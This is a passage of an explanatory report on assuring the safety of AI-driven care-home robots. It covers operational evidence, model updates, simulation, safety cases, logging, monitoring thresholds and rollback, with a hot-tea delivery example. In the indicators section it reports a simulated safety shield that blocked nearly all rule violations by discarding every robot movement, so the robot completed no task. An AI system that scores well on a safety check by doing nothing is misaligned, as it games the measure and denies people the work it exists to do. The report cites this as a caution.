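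Self-driving cars have the same problem on a larger scale. A 2016 report by RAND, a US research organisation, puts the death rate for human drivers at 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out that such calculations assume the vehicle and the way people use it stay the same. The hours a care-home robot spends in an empty corridor are therefore poor evidence of its safety in a crowded lounge.

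### How much old evidence is worth after an update

A model update breaks the assumption that the robot stays the same. Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* takes the strictest view, that changing one line of code or one neural network parameter invalidates every claim based on safe operating hours. The contributor cites a single bad firewall rule at the internet company Cloudflare, which disrupted much of the web in 2019. This view is too strict for the care-home robot, because earlier tests of its brakes and lid switch still count after a model update. Assessors still need to decide how much weight to give the old trips as evidence about the updated model.

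Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculated how much winter driving counts as evidence that a self-driving car will be safe in summer. For each season, they assumed 80% confidence that the car failed in fewer than 1 in 10,000 scenarios. They also assumed 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous than winter. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure were then worth about 120 summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios, adding the thousand winter ones raised confidence that the summer failure rate was below 1 in 1,000 from 84% to 90%, and further winter driving would have added little.

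Evidence from an old version can do little to support a safety claim about a new one. In an example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the first version of a car needed 69 million miles without a death to support a safety claim. Engineers were 80% confident that the second version was safer, but it still needed 170 million miles of its own to support the same claim, because that confidence was weaker support than the direct engineering evidence behind the first version. With 99% confidence, the second version could need no new miles.

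These results depend heavily on how sure engineers are that a change is harmless, and they rarely have good grounds for being 99% sure about a retrained model. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also kept the car's software fixed and left updates for future work, so a robot manufacturer shouldn't use their ratio of 1,000 to 120. The manufacturer can use old trips to decide what to test first, but it needs new evidence for anything the model controls.

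### What simulation, staged release and near misses can add

Sinha and colleagues conclude that a safety argument for a general-purpose robot must rely on offline evaluation, such as simulation. But it is hard to know how far to trust a simulator. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) ran some trials both in reality and in simulation, then used the difference to correct a much larger set of simulated trials. Suppose 95% of 1,000 simulated handovers succeed. Engineers also try 50 of them with the real robot, and those 50 succeed 94% of the time in simulation but only 86% in reality. Subtracting this 8-point gap from 95% gives a corrected estimate of 87%.

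This method needed 20–25% fewer real trials for about the same precision. That is useful for measuring success rates, which most studies estimate from only 20 to 40 real trials. It wouldn't make the long injury test practical, because cutting 300,000 hours by 25% would still leave 225,000. The method gave no benefit when the simulator was too far from reality.

Simulated tests can also leave out changes that happen during a task. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) tested fourteen robot models on 8,000 pairs of simulated tasks each, and in one task of each pair something changed during the attempt. Depending on the model, the change caused failure in 20.8% to 56.1% of the pairs where the robot succeeded without it. A care-home test should therefore include a resident who moves the cup while the robot is reaching for it.

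Releasing a robot or an update gradually can also limit harm. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) worked out how much future use a period without accidents can justify. If engineers start out 90% confident that a system has no dangerous design fault, any period without an accident supports about 94% confidence that a following period five times as long will also be free of accidents. Two months without an accident for five robots would therefore justify running 25 robots for the next two months. If the engineers start out 50% confident and require 95% confidence in the next period, the same two months would justify running the five robots for only 12 more days.

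The calculation works because a serious fault would probably have appeared early. It suits simple parts such as the lid switch, which might have no design fault. Nobody could plausibly be 90% confident that a learned model has none. The calculation also assumes that the robot and its use stay the same. A single accident cancels all the confidence gained.

Near misses happen more often than injuries, so a home can learn from them sooner. If a lid comes loose without a spill 3 times in 1,200 trips, the best estimate is 1 in 400, with a 95% range of about 1 in 140 to 1 in 1,900. This estimate is rough, but far more informative than knowing only that no one has been scalded yet. To work out the scald rate, the assessors would also need to know how often a loose lid leads to a scald. They can estimate this with cold water on a test rig, but people with frail hands may spill more than the rig does.

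### The safety case

No single test is enough, so engineers combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. The table shows the parts of a safety case for the hot tea example.

| Part | Hot-tea example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The robot scalds someone in this home less than once in 50 years on average |
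| Argument | Only open cups are likely to scald anyone. The wheels stay locked unless the tray switch detects a lid, and the switch fails at most 1 time in 1,000 |
| Evidence | About 3,000 trials of the switch without a failure, and a count of how often staff forget the lid |
| Assumptions | Staff forget the lid at most 20 times a year, a lid on the tray is always on the cup, and the gripper doesn't loosen it |

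The assumptions deserve the most attention. If staff defeat the switch once a month by putting a loose lid beside the cup, the robot will carry 12 open cups a year despite the switch. The claim allows 0.02 scalds a year, so even 3,000 perfect trials would then be almost irrelevant.

Several guides help engineers write such arguments. The top claim in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The argument then covers both the conditions the system was designed for and what happens outside them, for example if a visitor leads the care-home robot into the garden. SACE leaves the definition of "sufficiently safe" to others. It covers only work done before deployment, so a manufacturer needs a separate plan for the years of use.

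*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) covers only the learned component. Its six stages deal, in order, with the component's safety role, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Engineers have to repeat the deployment stage for every update and monitor the key assumptions during use. For example, if a pedestrian detector works only in daylight, the car measures the light and hands control to the driver when it gets too dark. AMLAS concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples before deployment. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to models that learn by trial and error.

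The American standard UL 4600 covers autonomous products more broadly. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes it as a structure for scrutinising the evidence behind safety claims at deployment.

Complete published safety cases for AI robots are hard to find. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents one for a learned component that detects pedestrians for a car's emergency brake, using AMLAS and its 34 kinds of evidence. *ACCESS* (2024) includes a case study of an underwater robot, with mathematical proofs about its safety controller, and explains how to re-evaluate the safety argument using data from the robot in operation. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) sets out what safety cases for rail, nuclear and underwater robots should cover. The nuclear case,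 for example, has to specify how the robot handles failures without human help. None of these machines has a task like handing drinks to frail people, so a manufacturer of care-home robots can copy the structure of these safety cases but little of their content.

### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them start from the conclusion that the system is safe and look for evidence to support it. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, one of which was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes the official reviewer, Charles Haddon-Cave, who wrote that the safety case "missed the key dangers" and was essentially a paperwork exercise. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, puts confirmation bias first among her objections to safety cases.

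Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a review of her paper, calls this a "bold statement". The higher rates are weak evidence against safety cases, because offshore drilling is dangerous with or without them, and regulators may require them because of that danger.

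The point about bias is much stronger, and supporters of safety cases largely concede it. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who helped to write SACE, reject some criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development. But they call the risk of confirmation bias credible. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it may be impossible to write a safety case free of this bias.

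*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) accepts that writing a safety case is motivated reasoning and proposes to balance it with motivated reasoning against the case. Developers build the strongest argument they can, and other people look for gaps in it, which engineers call defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a form for recording each defeater, its source and the claims it affects. For the tea, a card might read: "The switch detects a lid on the tray, but the lid may not be on the cup. Source: night nurse. Affects: the claim about scalds."

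This is a good reply only if the opponents are free to report serious gaps. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that an unstructured search for defeaters can also suffer from confirmation bias and become superficial. An opponent who reports to the sales director has a reason to find only small gaps. The manufacturer could pay an outside engineer a fixed fee and publish how many defeaters remain unresolved, and the home could ask a nurse and a relative to challenge the assumptions about daily life. Abandoning safety cases wouldn't remove the bias, because the manufacturer would still have to decide that the robot was safe enough to sell, and other people would have no specific written argument to challenge.

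### What to pass on at each handover

A safety case is useful only if the people who can keep its assumptions true know what those assumptions are. The record therefore has to identify the exact robot it describes. In *Physical AI* (2026), the release record for a fleet of laboratory robots lists the model, the processing of its inputs, the units of its outputs, the controller settings, the motor firmware and the supported hardware. It also links each robot to its own calibration. The units matter because a new model and an old controller may use different ones. If the model gives distances in millimetres and the controller reads them as centimetres, a 5-millimetre correction becomes 5 centimetres.

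*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the British engineering institution IET, extends this version control to data, communications and third-party code. A manufacturer that wants to keep its model secret can still supply a checksum, which identifies the version without revealing its contents.

| Handover | What the record should hold |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer to integrator | Permitted uses, hazards found and methods used, residual risks, exact versions, test results with the number of trials and the conditions, open defeaters, and assumptions about the building |
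| Integrator to care home | Routes, stopping distances measured on the home's own floor, safety settings, hazards found on site, and a named person for every assumption the home must keep true |
| Care home to manufacturer and integrator | Injuries, near misses, repairs, unexpected requests, and changes to floors, cups, staffing or supervision |
| Care home to the next owner | The technical record and repair history, without residents' data, and a list of the assumptions that applied only to the old building |

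The third row is the easiest to forget because no sale or installation prompts it. The purchase contract could require a short report every three months, even when nothing has happened.

Each test result also needs a record of the test conditions. "No lid came loose in 3,000 handovers" is misleading if every handover used new gripper pads and the home's robot has worn ones. *Physical AI* warns that a better fleet average can hide worse performance on one version of the gripper. Suppose lids come loose in 1 handover in 2,000. After an update, the rate falls to 1 in 5,000 on the 90% of robots with new pads but rises to 1 in 500 on the rest. The fleet average improves to about 1 in 2,600, even though lids come loose four times as often as before on the robots with old pads.

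### Logs that make a failure traceable

To explain a failure, investigators need to know which version was running, what the sensors detected, what the model planned, what the safety controller did, and what people saw and ordered. These records all need timestamps from a common clock. If the supervisor's screen is two seconds behind the robot's log, it may look as though the supervisor ignored an alert that hadn't yet arrived.

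The log also has to record the type of each error. Salako and Muhammad show that leaving this out can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. Suppose a robot decides 50,000 times whether to stop, somebody is in the way on 200 of those occasions, and the robot gets 4 decisions wrong. Four needless stops would be mostly a nuisance, but four failures to stop would mean that the robot failed on one in 50 of the occasions when somebody was in the way.

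After a protective stop, nobody can observe whether the robot would have hit someone. Salako and Muhammad explain that, to judge whether the stop was needed, analysts have to use data recorded before it to reconstruct what would have happened without it. A failure to stop may leave no trace, because the robot detected nothing. They cite a US trial of collision warnings in which vehicles recorded video and took sensor readings ten times a second, and analysts later sorted the results into valid, false and missed alerts.

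Continuous video in a care home would record people undressing, crying or receiving medical care. The home can get most of the benefit with much less footage:

- The robot keeps video for 24 hours and then deletes it, unless a protective stop, a contact or a member of staff marks a section for saving.
- A saved clip starts 30 seconds before the event and continues until somebody has checked the robot. A fixed length could cut off the most important part, as the short video in the Cruise accident did.
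- The robot keeps a text record of every delivery for longer, with the item, the recipient, the time and the software version.
- The video camera is off in bedrooms and bathrooms unless a resident has agreed to it, and the laser scanner stays on.

With four protective stops a day and clips of about a minute, the home would save about four minutes of video a day. Some harm appears more slowly, such as an illness that starts days after the robot delivers the wrong drink. The video will be gone by then, but staff can still check the text record to see what the robot delivered. That record contains health information, so only a few people should be able to open it, and the system should log each time they do.

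Buscemi and colleagues' checks on human oversight cover clear information, consent and tamper-evident logs, which keep a manufacturer or a home from editing the history unnoticed. Some residents with dementia can't consent, so the home needs to involve whoever can legally decide for them. It should also offer deliveries by staff to anyone who doesn't want to be filmed. Turning off the camera cuts off the video to both the robot's model and the remote supervisor, so the robot may have to stop at the bedroom door.

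### Indicators and thresholds

The home needs indicators that can show the robot is becoming more dangerous before anyone is injured. It needs them for both the robot and the people who oversee it. The thresholds below are starting points for one home.

| Indicator | Threshold | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Protective stops | 10 in a day, if the average is 4 | Look for a new version, obstacle or route |
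| Near misses | 1 involving a hot drink | Stop hot drinks until someone finds the cause |
| Completed deliveries | Below 95% in a week | Check whether the robot is stopping or refusing too often |
| Missed alerts | 1 in the monthly drill | Repeat the drill and review the supervisor's workload |
| Response time | More than 1 alert in 20 takes over 10 seconds | Reduce the number of robots per supervisor |
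| Overrides | Half or twice the usual monthly number | Ask staff why, then stage some faults |

Thresholds have to allow for chance. If protective stops occur at random and average four a day, a threshold of ten stops a day will cause a false alarm about once every 120 days. A threshold of six would cause one about every five days, and staff would soon ignore the alarms. Real stops come in clusters, for instance on visiting days, so the home should adjust the threshold after a few weeks.

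The table includes completed deliveries because a robot can score well on safety by doing nothing. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) describe being misled by such a score in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*. They built a software shield for a simulated robot arm and judged it by how many rule violations it prevented. On five of six tasks, it prevented at least 98% of them, but it did so by discarding the robot's movements, and the robot didn't complete a single task.

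A fall in overrides is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the robot has improved or that nurses have stopped checking it. Only staged faults can distinguish between the two, and small drills can't do so quickly. If a supervisor catches all ten staged alerts in a month, this shows only that they miss fewer than about 30%. A year of such drills without a miss lowers that limit to 2.5%, provided the job hasn't changed in the meantime.

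Sinha and colleagues also want safety metrics graded by severity. If a home counts all spills together, a drop from ten in one month to three in another could look like an improvement, even if the ten were cold water and the three were hot tea.

### Reporting incidents and reopening the assessment

If the robot injures someone, staff first free and treat the person, keep the robot from moving and save the recordings. On the same day, the care manager should ask everyone involved, including the remote supervisor, what they saw, to avoid a delay like the one after the Cruise accident. The home then reports to the manufacturer, and either may also have to inform the authorities.

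Sharing reports between homes reveals rare faults much sooner, just as pooling their trips speeds up testing. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) recommends collecting reports of near misses as well as injuries, and updating the safety argument as they come in. Staff will report near misses only if reporting is quick and nobody punishes them for it. If the log records 20 loose lids and staff reported only two, the reporting system has failed, whatever the trend in reports.

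Some events should reopen the assessment without waiting for an indicator:

- an injury, or a near miss that contradicts an assumption
- a new version of the model, the safety controller or the supervisor's screen
- a repair that changes the gripper, brakes, cameras or scanner
- new cups, flooring, furniture or routes
- a new resident with needs that the assessment didn't consider
- more robots per supervisor, or fewer staff on a shift
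- a newly discovered security hole

If every assumption in the record has its own label, assessors can quickly find the entries that a change affects. A yearly review is still worthwhile because gradual changes, such as residents becoming frailer, don't happen on a particular date.

### One entry through a model update

Entry 12 in the care home's record covers hot tea spilling on a resident during a delivery. The home runs version 4.1 of the model, and the manufacturer now offers 4.2, which delivers faster and drops fewer cups. In its change list, the manufacturer says that it trained 4.2 on new recordings and that 4.2 grips cups more firmly. The list doesn't include passing distance, because nobody at the manufacturer measured how close the robot comes to armchairs as it passes them.

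The home runs 4.2 in the background for a week before letting it control anything. AMLAS calls this a shadow deployment. While 4.1 makes the usual 280 trips, 4.2 receives the same camera images and plans its own routes. The manufacturer's engineer and the care manager then go through the assumptions in entry 12.

| Assumption | With version 4.2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The robot passes armchairs at 1.2 metres | Its planned routes pass at 70 centimetres | Fails |
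| It makes about 4 protective stops a day | It would make about 120 | Fails |
| The gripper doesn't loosen the lid | It grips harder | Unknown |
| The lid switch and wheel lock work without the model | Neither has changed | Holds |
| The supervisor has about 15 seconds to check the tray picture | The top speed and the distance are the same | Holds |

The shadow week reveals the same two problems as the overnight update without exposing any resident to them. It can't resolve the question about the lid, because 4.2 never touches a cup.

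The manufacturer fixes the passing distance with an ordinary software rule that keeps planned routes at least 1.2 metres from the armchairs. The resulting version, 4.2.1, runs in the background for two more days. Meanwhile, the manufacturer tests the new grip on a rig with the type of lid used in the home and equally worn gripper pads. No lid comes loose in 3,000 handovers, so the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000.

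Next, the robot running 4.2.1 makes 60 trips with cold water over two afternoons while a care worker walks beside it. These trips would reveal a bad installation, but they can't rule out a problem that occurs less than about once in 20 trips. The care worker also has the robot repeat tasks that older updates had fixed, such as stopping for a dropped napkin. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) includes a similar check because a retrained model can lose a skill that an earlier version had.

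Each person signs for what they can check. The manufacturer's safety engineer signs for the test results and the software's compatibility with this robot. The care manager signs for the assumptions about cups, residents and staff, and decides whether the robot may carry tea. The integrator signs only if the map, the sensors or the safety settings have changed. *RoboLineage* (2026) describes software that prepares a deployment ticket with the evidence, the unresolved risks, the required approvals and the version to return to. The software can recommend a release, but a person has to confirm it.

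The entry also states when the home must restore 4.1: after any contact with a person, a loose lid on a hot drink, or ten protective stops in one day. If the distance rule failed and 4.2.1 stopped three times on every trip, it would reach ten stops on its fourth trip. Automatic checks also need human review. In the simulations by Qin and colleagues, pre-release tests blocked all 12 deliberately bad updates but also rejected 22.5% of the good ones. A detector that monitored for falling performance after release caught only 9 of the 12 bad updates.

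Going back to version 4.1 also means restoring its matching controller settings, checking the calibration and repeating a short series of cold-water trips. The old version may behave differently now because the home may have moved the armchairs. In *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), rollback succeeded in 79.6% of attempts when sensors, motors or conditions had drifted after an update. If rollback fails, or if 4.1 contains a security hole that the update closed, the robot stays parked and staff carry the tea.

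Even a month without a spill is weak evidence about version 4.2.1, so the care manager keeps 4.1 available and leaves the entry marked provisional. The home can keep serving tea because the claim about scalds depends mainly on the lid switch, and the update didn't affect the switch's 3,000 trials.
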